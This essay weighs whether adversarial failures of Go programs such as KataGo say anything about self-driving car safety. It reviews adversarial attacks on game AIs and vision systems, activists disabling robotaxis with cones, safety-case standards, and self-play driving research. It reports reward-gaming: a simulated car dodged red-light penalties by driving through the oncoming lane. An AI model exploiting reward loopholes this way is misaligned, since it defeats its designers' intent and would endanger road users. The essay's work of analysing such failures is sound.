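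Chollet proposed a test of this sort for AI in general, a set of visual puzzles called ARC, in which the solver has to work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples. Work on ARC supports the distinction between skill and efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. That objection applies even more strongly to cars, and an ARC score would be weak evidence of how a system behaves at a blocked junction.

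### Does the failure come from how these systems learn?

Cantrell connects Go to cars through a diagnosis of KataGo's failure. Cantrell first wrote that KataGo had built its model from what humans do, then corrected the post after readers pointed out that it had learned from games against itself. The ring tactic was missing from the training games either way, but the correction matters because Cantrell had blamed systems that imitate patterns with "no experience to check against". KataGo did have such experience, since it learned from the actual results of its games, and it still had the gap. A car could likewise have plenty of experience that hardly ever includes the situation that matters.

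There is good evidence that the weakness extends beyond one program. While Wang and colleagues were attacking KataGo, a team at DeepMind trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, the self-taught successor to AlphaGo. According to Wang and colleagues, that opponent won 90 per cent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 per cent when it searched with 800 visits per move. Gleave and colleagues call the two results strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. But that approach combines self-play with tree search, whereas Waymo's cars learned largely from records of real driving.

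The evidence that applies to cars comes from outside games. Russell notes that researchers have found weaknesses like those of image classifiers in systems for speech, handwriting and text, none of which depends on self-play. Mitchell attributes much of this brittleness to shortcuts learned in training, and KataGo's faulty way of counting liberties may be one. Self-driving cars also use neural networks to interpret their surroundings. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* compares a car's software, which interprets a scene by drawing on labelled images, to a language model guessing the next word, and argues that the failures of both are hard to predict. The failures in games and cars therefore plausibly share a cause, though a broad one. A car's perception probably has blind spots, but this evidence doesn't show how large they are or whether the car's other safeguards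 would catch the resulting errors.

Language models can now do far harder mathematics than the addition they once failed at. Cantrell gave chatbots' failure at three-digit addition as another symptom of the same gap, and Russell told the Senate that language models still could not add long numbers reliably despite millions of examples. Both read the failure as a sign of something missing, but it was not permanent, and this should lower confidence that any particular blind spot in a car is permanent.

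### Bizarre situations and ordinary ones

A reader gave the thread's best example of a driver handling something new. The reader first came across a pilot vehicle, which leads a line of traffic through roadworks, in rural Alberta, Canada, and learned what to do from a sign. The reader argued that nobody can use words to tell a self-driving car how to deal with something new, and Cantrell passed this on with approval. That was a fair description of most driving software in 2023, but it is less accurate now that Waymo's system includes a model trained on text as well as images. Even so, a system that can interpret a sign may not follow it correctly through a confusing site.

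Critics still make Cantrell's argument, and some now base it on ordinary scenes. Ponemon Sullivan Report's *As AI enteres the real world, it’s going to crash* (2026) discusses reports that Waymo cars had driven between cones marking a closed lane. It calls this "a ridiculous engineering failure", because construction is common on highways, and treats it as another of the real-world exceptions that have troubled self-driving cars for over a decade. The failure fits the prediction that machines will fail at the seemingly obvious. It also weakens the idea that the danger lies mainly in very rare scenes, since a company can test for lane closures as often as it likes.

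### The Teslas and the Marines

To show that cars already fail in this way, Cantrell asked readers to think of reports of self-driving Teslas suddenly swerving or accelerating into an obvious crash. The reports of swerving should be considered separately from the reports of acceleration.

A fatal crash in California in March 2018 partly supports Cantrell's view. Mind Matters (2018) reported a few months later that a Tesla Model X had steered towards a barrier and sped up just before impact, for reasons still unclear. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates major crashes, concluded in 2020 that Tesla's Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that the driver, probably distracted by a game on his phone, had not reacted. An attentive person would have seen the barrier, so the software made the kind of error he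 describes. But Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that depended on a person watching the road, and the Board attributed the crash partly to the driver.

Reports of Teslas accelerating by themselves are less convincing. In January 2021 NHTSA turned down a petition for a defect investigation into sudden acceleration in Teslas, because the evidence pointed to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. A report that a car "suddenly accelerated" is therefore weak evidence about its software until someone examines the vehicle's data.

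Cantrell also linked to a story about US Marines that is often used to illustrate brittle AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor unnoticed, and the system detected none of them. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

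The story comes from a single source, Phil Root, the deputy director of a DARPA office, who told it to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, for Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. Press coverage repeated the book, and Futurism worked from excerpts that an editor at The Economist had posted on Twitter. These accounts include no test report, error rates or description of the software. The story is believable, but it is an official's recollection of one exercise rather than a documented experiment.

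Even if every detail is right, the exercise is weak evidence about modern robotaxis. Six days of one squad walking about is a tiny training set, and it would be surprising if a system trained on it had recognised a somersault. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023. He also stressed that armies face opponents who are trying to fool them, which driverless cars seldom do. The exercise does illustrate distribution shift clearly, because the system had been trained only on examples of people walking.

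### Human drivers have strange failures too

Several people objected to Cantrell that humans also fail in odd ways. A user called adredish added that we are used to human failures and mostly work around them. Cantrell agreed that human failures should not surprise anyone, but replied that this familiarity creates blind spots about how AI can fail. Cantrell argued that engineers should therefore treat no failure as "too weird, too stupid, or too obvious to consider", look hard for unexpected failures, and build in redundancy.

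Familiarity matters because engineers can design roads around the errors they expect. They know that people get sleepy, for example, so they put rumble strips at the edge of motorways to wake drivers who are drifting off. A self-driving car doesn't get sleepy, but it may fail somewhere that no engineer thought to protect. Two drivers who make the same number of errors can therefore do different amounts of harm, if the road is designed for only one driver's errors and other drivers expect only those.

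Familiar human failures still do harm. A commenter on Mike the Mad Biologist's 2019 post pointed out that bad driving kills tens of thousands of people every year, and argued that a car only has to do slightly better than people across all situations, weighted by how often each occurs. Another commenter described drivers in St Louis whose manoeuvres made no sense to anyone. Cantrell's reply gives a reason to count an unfamiliar failure as worse than a familiar one, but not as worse than any number of familiar ones.

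In a later thread, *TL;DR* (2024), Cantrell recalled once thinking that self-driving cars were promising because people drive so badly, and a machine is at least never drunk or texting. He changed his mind for two reasons. He thought easier travel would lead to more of it. He had also expected engineers to narrow the problem, with consistent driving, perhaps standard signals on roads, and people taking over in novel situations such as construction zones. Instead, he wrote, companies were trying to replace human drivers outright with cars that behaved in ways "even less predictable than humans". He gave no failure rates to support this.

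Robotaxis are closer to the design Cantrell wanted than the thread suggests, since operators limit where they drive and remote staff can help them. A column in Communications of the ACM argued that no car on public roads was yet truly self-driving, because each had a person on board or someone watching remotely. Cantrell's view of software implies, though, that keeping a person available for the exceptions is good engineering. This works only if the car's software detects that it needs help or the staff notice in time.

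## The view that games say little about cars either way

A sceptic can accept everything that Wang and colleagues found about KataGo and still deny that it has any bearing on cars. On this view, results at Go are evidence only about Go, so neither a win over a champion nor a loss to a tactic involving a ring of stones is a reason to think a driving system more or less safe.

In 2018, before anyone had attacked KataGo, engineers on a system safety mailing list had a version of this argument about a database of ingenious solutions that AI programs had found to their tasks. Peter Ladkin objected that nobody had connected these examples to harm, and that engineers usually talk about safety in terms of harm. Olwen Morgan replied that engineers would learn to handle AI in critical systems only by building up experience of what can go wrong. Walter (2018), in *AI and safety*, added that the programs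 seemed to have obeyed all their rules, so the examples mainly exposed gaps in the rules.

Losing at Go harms nobody either, so Ladkin's objection applies to KataGo unless Go and driving are alike in the ways that matter. They differ in several ways, and some of the differences suggest that self-driving cars would do worse.

### An opponent who looks for the flaw

Wang and colleagues spent 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years of work for a single graphics processor, training the cyclic adversary to beat one Go program, KataGo. Traffic has no such opponent. A Go opponent gains whatever KataGo loses, but other road users suffer too if a robotaxi hits them, so they usually brake, sound the horn or get out of the way.

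In the harm formula, let s be a game in which a large ring of KataGo's stones is in real danger. Wu estimates that such rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so KataGo would lose fewer than one game in 1,000 to the flaw even if it lost every time. The adversary won about 973 games in 1,000 against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The network had the same blind spot in both cases, and a defeat was equally bad, but the adversary raised f(s), the frequency of the situation, from almost zero to near certainty. This multiplied the expected loss roughly a thousandfold.

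KataGo's flaw is close to harmless without an opponent who exploits it. A car has much less room for error, though. A Go program that loses one game in 1,000 to a blunder is still superhuman, but nobody would accept a taxi that crashed on one trip in 1,000.

People do sometimes exploit robotaxis. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes how two members of Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group of anti-car activists, ran up to an empty driverless car in San Francisco in 2023 and set a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car's lights started flashing and it stopped moving, and the activists expected it to stay there until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times in a few months. Taylor (2023), *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, reports that it also posted a video of the method as part of a campaign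 against the expansion of Waymo and its rival Cruise. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that Waymo called the protest "vandalism".

The activists needed no graphics processors or copy of the software, and once they knew the trick they could repeat it whenever they liked. But the failure was unlike KataGo's, because stopping is sensible when something lands on the car. A human driver would probably stop too, and the main difference is that the driver could then get out and remove the cone. The harm was also small, since the activists first checked that nobody was inside.

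Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student who studied the behaviour of driverless cars, told KQED that ordinary objects on the road can cause dangerous driving, including abrupt halts and swerves. Wan attributed this partly to developers programming the cars to be so cautious. Wan used open-source data, so the finding may not hold for Waymo or Cruise.

Someone more hostile might try to do worse than stop a car. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes an experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign could make a vision algorithm misclassify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The researchers fooled only an algorithm, and a whole robotaxi might have a map that shows the stop sign. Even so, Gleave and colleagues' warning about security-critical uses applies to robotaxis more than it first appears, because some people have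 a motive to attack them.

A large fleet also encounters rare situations without anyone arranging them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, which Waymo (2026) equates to over 300 human lifetimes of driving. If an odd situation arises once in ten million miles, most people would never encounter it, but the fleet would have encountered it about 27 times. A Go adversary can create such situations far more often, but 27 encounters are enough to make a dangerous flaw matter.

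### Being able to stop

A self-driving car can slow down when its confidence is low, which often turns a dangerous mistake into a delay. A Go player has no such option, because the only alternative to placing a stone is to pass, which gives the opponent a free move. This is an advantage for the car, but KataGo also had plenty of time to save its ring of stones and didn't use it, because it rated its chance of winning as very high. A car that misreads the road with similar confidence would have no reason to slow down.

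Whether stopping is safe also depends on how other people react. Cummings describes a low-speed collision in Las Vegas in 2017 between a driverless shuttle and an articulated lorry. The lorry driver was backing up very slowly to get more room and expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have, but the shuttle could not reverse.

### Learning from people instead of copies

The difference in training may be the best reason to think that cars are safer than the Go result suggests. When a Go program with a different kind of network also lost to the cyclic attack, Tseng and colleagues concluded that the cause was either the AlphaZero style of training or deep learning in general. They consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may stop exploring and settle on a method of judging groups that fails badly on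 rings.

If they are right, cars should be less exposed. Waymo's software learned first from recordings of human driving, and human drivers vary far more than copies of KataGo do. Some are drunk, lost or angry, so the company doesn't have to invent drivers who behave in these ways. But if the cause is deep learning in general, this variety helps only as far as it covers the situation the car is in.

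Recordings of human driving also have gaps. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents a Waymo model that treats the paths of road users like sentences in a language and predicts how they will continue. Its performance improves with more data and a larger model. But such a model has the least data on situations few people have driven through, such as a worker waving cars onto the wrong side of the road. Human data therefore probably helps a car handle unusual drivers more than unusual scenes.

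### More than one network

KataGo has one network and a search. A robotaxi adds several kinds of sensor, hand-written checks and remote staff who can advise the car. Hand-written rules can work very well against a known fault. For example, one stopped KataGo from passing too early. Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that the company's models could see far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more of them removed.

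How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's planner, its onboard check and its remote staff each miss one hazard in 100. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same hazard is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. If whatever fools the planner always fools the other two as well, the chance is still one in 100. KataGo's search was a second layer of a sort, but it relied on the same network to evaluate positions, so it shared much of the blind spot.

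A crash in March 2023 shows that a car can have the right information and fail to use it. A Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus, which many experts had thought nearly impossible for a car with lidar, radar and cameras. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that, according to Cruise, a faulty model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus. The lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the model rejected the lidar data. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in a presentation that October that "there is more to safety than lots of sensors" (Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*).

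Waymo explained in 2025 that it builds its driving software, its simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving on a single foundation model, a large network that it adapts to each job. A blind spot in that model could affect both the car and the tests meant to reveal it. The separate onboard check is valuable because it might not have the same blind spot.

Remote staff are limited in a different way, because they can't help if the car is confidently wrong and doesn't contact them. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the car should recognise when it can't handle a situation, move to a safe state and send its sensor data to a person. The person then gives guidance, which the car compares with its own perceptions before deciding whether to accept it. The arrangement therefore depends on the car's judgment both when it requests help and when it receives guidance. Remote staff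 can also become overloaded. In *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (Physics Today, 2026), Cummings says that Waymo's cars stopped during a power cut in San Francisco because they were all waiting for their remote operators to respond.

### Is Go an easy case?

Most of the differences so far have favoured cars, though with limits, but the task itself favours Go programs. The rules of Go never change, and KataGo receives the exact position, yet it still misjudged one. A car can also misjudge a situation, and because it depends on perception, it can fail to detect what is there. Cummings lists conditions that have caused computer vision to fail: snow over lane markings, a branch in front of a sign, and a motorcycle lying on its side.

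Tseng and colleagues build an argument on this. They expected Go to be an unusually favourable place to make a neural network robust, meaning good in the worst case, for four reasons:

- Go programs are far better than people on average, whereas vision and language systems had struggled to surpass them.
- An attacker has only a limited set of legal moves.
- Go is a contest by nature, so making a program harder to beat needn't conflict with making it play well.
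- The researchers already had a clear target in the cyclic attack, which a person can easily teach a novice to defend against.

Since their defences failed even there, they conclude that robustness will probably be harder still in open-ended tasks in the real world.

This argument works only if Go is easier than driving in every respect that matters, and the third reason supports both sides. A contest gives a program plenty of practice against opposition, but the opponents it meets in use will also seek out its worst positions. A car gets less of that practice and needs it less. Wang and colleagues also concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, which counts against the argument.

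The answer also depends on the kind of robustness, which Tseng and colleagues define in three ways. A program is "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a losing blunder that a human would not commit. The other two definitions concern how much computation it takes to train a successful attacker, and how well the program can overcome its weaknesses by computing for longer. Cantrell's worry about cars is close to the first definition, but without the attacker. The Go experiments give good reason to think that anyone who attacked a driving system as hard as these teams attacked KataGo would find a weakness, but much less reason to expect that weakness to appear in ordinary traffic.

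### Evidence from the car itself

Safety engineers avoid these comparisons by demanding evidence from the system in question under the conditions in which it will operate. Two examples from Cummings's work show why. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but critics judged it a costly and potentially deadly failure when IBM extended it to cancer care. Boeing's 737 had been flying for over 50 years when the company added new control software to the 737 MAX, and people wrongly assumed that the old record covered the new software. By the same reasoning, a program's victories at Go don't show that a self-driving car is safe, since the two systems have even less in common than two versions of the same aircraft.

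Cummings calls a system brittle when it can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Demonstrations can hide brittleness, because the company chooses the conditions. She uses NASA's nine-level scale of technological maturity, on which a technology moves from level 6 to level 7 when it goes from a relevant environment to a realistic one. In 2021 she put driverless cars at level 6, because companies had mostly shown them in places such as Arizona and California and they still had trouble with rain, snow and low sun. Robotaxis have since become an everyday service in several cities, so that rating is out of date for the areas and weather in which they run, but her distinction between relevant and realistic environments still applies when a company moves to a new climate.

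A more recent test by Cummings's group provides direct evidence of how cars behave. The researchers drove several recent car models towards an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour, with the automatic driving mode on, and repeated the test a couple of hundred times. One driver-assistance system could not reliably detect the dummy. The result is directly relevant to anyone who owns a car with that system, but it isn't evidence about Waymo, whose cars use different software and sensors.

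Engineers organise such evidence in a safety case. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. For example, a company might claim that its robotaxis stay out of closed lanes in Phoenix. It would explain how the cars recognise cones, signs and workers, what they do if they miss one, and how the company learns about new roadworks. It would support this explanation with test runs, simulations and driving records. An assessor could challenge any step, perhaps by asking what happens when a crew marks the closure with barrels.

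The main standard for safety cases of this kind is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards body, published in April 2020. Koopman led its development. The first edition ran to 281 pages but prescribed no particular technology or test. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told Mobility Engineering (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). The standard covers the quality of the safety argument, which companies have to maintain throughout the product's life. The third edition added driverless lorries and calls for both self-assessment and independent assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

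KataGo's wins and losses do not belong in a self-driving car's safety case, because they concern a different application in a different environment. The safety case should cover traffic cones placed on the bonnet, because the scope of UL 4600 includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, abuse and physical attacks (UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*), and the cone tactic has been foreseeable since 2023. The standard states that its requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and that design teams should add to its lists of things to consider.

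That warning points to a weakness in the whole approach. A safety case covers a specific environment, and nobody can fully specify a street. Koopman (2025) asks in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* whether the usual definition of a safety case is broken, since a driverless car's surroundings keep changing and contain unexpected obstacles and vehicles. In 2026, the newsletter *Weekly News* quoted Koopman's view that "edge cases are never going away". This concern is close to Cantrell's, and an engineer can reach it without mentioning Go.

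In his book *Embodied AI Safety*, Koopman tries to adapt safety engineering to this problem. The book was announced in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to the same engineers' mailing list. "Embodied AI" means machine learning that acts in the physical world, as in robotaxis and household robots. At a conference in June 2026, Koopman said that "everyone is struggling with the safety of these devices", including how to evaluate it (James (2026)). In a talk also called *Embodied AI Safety*, he explains that one of the book's themes is that engineers should make a system satisfy many separate constraints instead of minimising a single figure for risk. With this approach, a company could not use a low overall crash rate to excuse negligent driving in one kind of situation.

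Some safety engineers do bring other kinds of AI into the discussion. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings compares self-driving cars with chatbots because both struggle when the world doesn't match their training data. If chatbots' mistakes are relevant to cars for that reason, then KataGo's are too. Knowing about a general weakness of neural networks can help an assessor decide what to test for, but only tests of the car can show whether it has the weakness and how much harm would follow.

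KataGo's history is of limited use in assessing cars. Years of ordinary play had not exposed its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones, so an assessor of a car with a clean record in ordinary use should also ask whether anyone has deliberately searched for failures, and how thoroughly.

Outsiders often can't find out how well a company has shown that its self-driving cars are safe. Waymo (2025) published the criteria it uses to decide whether its system is ready for the road, and said it hoped to show how it holds itself accountable, but criteria are not the completed safety argument and its evidence. In October 2025, a member of the engineers' mailing list asked whether Waymo had a public safety case that outsiders had verified. Ladkin, who had been sceptical in 2018, answered "I don't know" (Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*), though he expected separate cases to exist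 for California, Arizona and London.

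## The view that game methods carry over to machines

Some researchers have used self-play in a simulator, the method that produced KataGo, to teach programs to drive. They accept that skill at Go does not transfer to driving, but they think the training method does.

Andrulis, a founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, made an early version of the argument with Meyer and other colleagues in *Domain-Level Explainability* (2020). They argued that experience with complex games gives reason to expect superhuman results in real applications too. Their examples were move 37 of AlphaGo's second Go game against Lee Sedol, which overturned centuries of received wisdom, and OpenAI Five, a program that beat some of the world's best players of the video game Dota 2. But they conceded that a representative test in the real world is often impossible, and that a trivial change, such as a different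 random seed, could drastically alter what a program learned.

The forecast was partly right. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) list successes of reinforcement learning outside games, including controlling plasma in fusion reactors and navigating balloons. They also warn that programs trained this way are exceptionally prone to finding loopholes that let them earn the reward without doing what the designer wanted.

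Optimists also argue that driving programs can benefit from practice in simulation. As a program improves in self-play, the traffic around it improves too, and *TerraZero* (2026) describes how this produces increasingly hard situations without anyone having to design them. A simulated car can also crash millions of times without hurting anyone. With enough practice, it might meet situations that no human driver would see in a lifetime.

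### Learning to drive without human examples

The best-known attempt comes from Apple, where Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built a simulator called Gigaflow that runs 38,400 small worlds at once (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Each world contains up to 150 road users heading for random destinations on one of eight artificial maps. A single neural network controls all of them, from lorries to pedestrians. It earns rewards for reaching destinations and keeping to its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration.

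The team varied the size of these rewards and penalties between road users, so some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. For each road user, the network received that user's settings as an input but not anyone else's, so it had to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbours. This partly answers the objection that self-play produces too little variety, because Gigaflow's training included many bad drivers, whereas copies of KataGo are all trained to play well.

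A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, nearly four times the distance Waymo's fleet had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The run took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Most of the driving was uneventful and of little use for training, so the training method discarded up to 80 per cent of the steps and kept those where an action had turned out noticeably better or worse than expected.

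Some skills appeared only after extensive training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 10 billion training steps, cars in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion they all did so reliably. The trained network could also turn back or circle the block when it couldn't get through, and it changed its route for an obstruction 156 metres away. Nobody had scripted these manoeuvres, and they resemble the common-sense solutions that Cantrell thought a machine would miss.

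However, the simulator represented each fixed obstacle as a stationary vehicle and supplied its position and size, so the network never had to work out whether an object was a cone, a fire hose or a person waving it back. Its success shows that self-play can teach a car to get around an obstacle, but many bizarre scenes are difficult because the car must first identify what is in front of it.

The Apple team then tested the network on three outside benchmarks without further training. CARLA uses hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax recreate short recordings of real streets. The network beat programs that specialists had trained or designed for each benchmark. It had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, but it had never encountered the real streets in nuPlan and Waymax or the errors in their sensor data. The results are good evidence that its skill extends beyond the training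 simulator. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged that only five were both avoidable and the network's fault.

The most striking figure needs more caution. In a long simulation, the network's cars averaged over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. But the same network drove every vehicle in the simulation, and all of them were set to put safety first, so the figure measures how well the network drives among careful copies of itself. The team says that nobody can make claims about such programs in the physical world until they have been transferred there, and that its own work largely left out perception.

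### The trouble with practising on copies

Drivers have to coordinate with each other, which a Go program never has to do with its opponent. Keeping left works as well as keeping right if everyone does the same, so a program that practises only with itself may settle on a convention that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

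*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives an example of such conventions. The Estonian team followed Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope eventually to use the result in a real car. They staged 63 encounters in which two cars would have collided at a junction or roundabout if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, which had a yield line. When the researchers hid those lines from the program, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The program had learned to avoid collisions without learning who had priority. A human driver on the main road would expect it to wait, and one on the side road would be surprised to be let through.

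The program did worse with pedestrians. When someone was waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39 per cent of cases. When the person was already crossing, it usually passed behind them, but in 15 per cent of cases it passed in front.

The program also found a loophole at traffic lights. The simulator drew each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that crossed it. The program sometimes moved into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed 16 per cent to this trick. Most of the others arose because two simulators defined running a light differently, so the raw count exaggerates the problem. Still, the trick would be very dangerous on a street, and a person wouldn't regard it as obeying the signal.

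These results don't refute Apple's, because the Estonian networks were about a tenth of the size and had far less practice. They scored between 17 and 30 on CARLA's tests, compared with between 92 and 99 for Gigaflow's, and Sisask and colleagues concluded that the Estonian networks' collision rates were still too high for real roads. But more practice would not necessarily remove the faults in the rewards, because it also gives a program more time to find the loopholes.

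One remedy is to add a little human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a small model to imitate people. They then trained a second program through self-play, with this quantity to minimise:

total loss = L + λ × D

L is the usual loss in reinforcement learning, which falls as the program earns more reward. D measures how much the program's choices differ from the imitation model's in the situations the program meets, and λ sets how much that difference matters. The program can therefore depart from human habits only where doing so earns enough reward.

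The researchers tested the system on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes that it had not trained on. It drove one car while the other cars repeated what their human drivers had done.

| Training | Human driving used | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then fine-tuning in simulation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
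| Self-play with a human anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% |

The collisions also became less severe. With human data, the share involving a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3 per cent to 2 per cent. This is an improvement in safety as well as skill, and it supports the optimists' claim that self-play can add something that imitation lacks.

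An at-fault collision rate of 0.7 per cent is still high. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so the rate equals about one at-fault collision per 21 minutes of simulated driving. The recorded cars couldn't react, which makes the test harsher than driving on a real street. On the 200 hardest scenes, the rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. Cornelisse and colleagues call the transfer to real roads an open question.

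Driving may not need self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a program that practised among copies of itself with one that practised among cars that replayed recordings or followed simple rules. Self-play brought no consistent advantage. If that holds more widely, developers could keep the huge amount of simulated practice but drop self-play, which some researchers suspect caused KataGo's flaw.

### Drones, racing cars and fighter jets

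In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a real indoor course. Swift learned to fly through a series of gates by trial and error in simulation. Because a simulator never quite matches a real drone, the researchers then recorded real flights, measured how the drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, and trained it further with those differences included.

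Swift shows that a program trained mainly in simulation can control a fast physical machine with its own camera and motion sensor, but it is much weaker evidence of safety. Swift did not account for its opponent's position, and most of its losses involved hitting the other drone or a gate. Its vision also relied on the course looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could disrupt it. Swift had not learned to recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot can carry on if the drone still works. These are failures under changed conditions, where Cantrell expected trouble.

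*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that had to learn to race fairly as well as fast in a realistic racing video game. Racing stewards decide who caused a collision partly by judgement, so the researchers had no exact rule to give the program. They instead penalised several kinds of contact, and had to balance the penalties so that Sophy was neither reckless nor so timid that others could push past it. Sophy's team lost to leading human players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then beat them by 104 to 52 that October.

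The researchers also noticed a problem that Go doesn't have. If the driver in front makes a poor choice, such as braking too early, the driver behind may get the penalty. A program trained only against expert opponents won't have learned to allow for such mistakes, so they trained Sophy against a mixture of its earlier versions and the game's slower built-in drivers. Sophy's good conduct is evidence that a program can learn to share a track, but Sophy drove only in the game, and a racetrack has no pedestrians, junctions or roadworks.

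A program can win simulated air combat with a tactic that people would not allow outside a simulator. At DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials in August 2020, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated combat. The program received its opponent's exact position and often won with head-on gun attacks, which air forces restrict in training because the aircraft might collide.

DARPA and the US Air Force later tested machine-learning programs in the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to DARPA's account in April 2024, the team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The programs had to follow flight-safety rules, and safety pilots were on board. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it, and the safety pilots did not have to take over. The method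 carried over to a real aircraft, with a lot of extra engineering. But the flights were in controlled airspace against an opponent following the same safety rules, so they provide little evidence of how such a program would handle a stranger doing something odd on a street.

### From the simulator to the street

*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) gives two reasons why a program that drives well in a simulator can still fail in a real car. The program may depend on information that no real car has, such as a perfect overhead view of the road, and a steering command may affect a real car differently from a simulated one. The researchers adapted both the inputs and the commands, then ran a CARLA-trained program on a full-scale vehicle without training it further on real roads. They describe such deployments as still very limited.

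The Estonian team encountered the second problem even in simulation. Its program made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers randomly varied the strength of the steering and acceleration during training.

Work on the first problem has also started. Earlier self-play programs for driving received a list of objects and their positions, whereas *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained one directly on simulated images. This is closer to what a self-driving car has to do, though simulated images include only what their designers knew how to render.

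Companies already use simulation heavily, usually alongside human driving data. Waymo explains that its simulated traffic reacts to the car because vehicles in a replayed recording would not respond to what the car does. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes that its fleet has never recorded. Examples include a tornado, an elephant, a wrong-facing lorry blocking the road and a flooded cul-de-sac. Engineers can request a scene in ordinary language.

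This is a strong reply to the complaint that cars learn only from what they have met. But Waymo's developers had to think of the elephant scene themselves, so success in it wouldn't meet Chollet's harder test of handling what the developers had not foreseen. Simulating a scene also doesn't guarantee that a car will behave well in the real one. Waymo's examples included floodwater, and flooded roads led to a recall in the same year.

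How far anyone can trust simulated practice depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless vehicles, runs matching tests in simulation and in the real world and compares how the vehicle drives. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the company reports a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, thinks developers should have to prove realism before regulators rely on simulated tests. This requirement is sensible, but a matching test needs a real drive for comparison, so it can't easily check scenes that are too rare or dangerous to stage.

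In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), researchers improved a driving program through practice in a learned simulation. The improved program adjusted its speed better and avoided more collision risks than a leading alternative. The researchers tested it on scenes kept out of training, but those scenes also ran in simulation, so the result has a similar limit.

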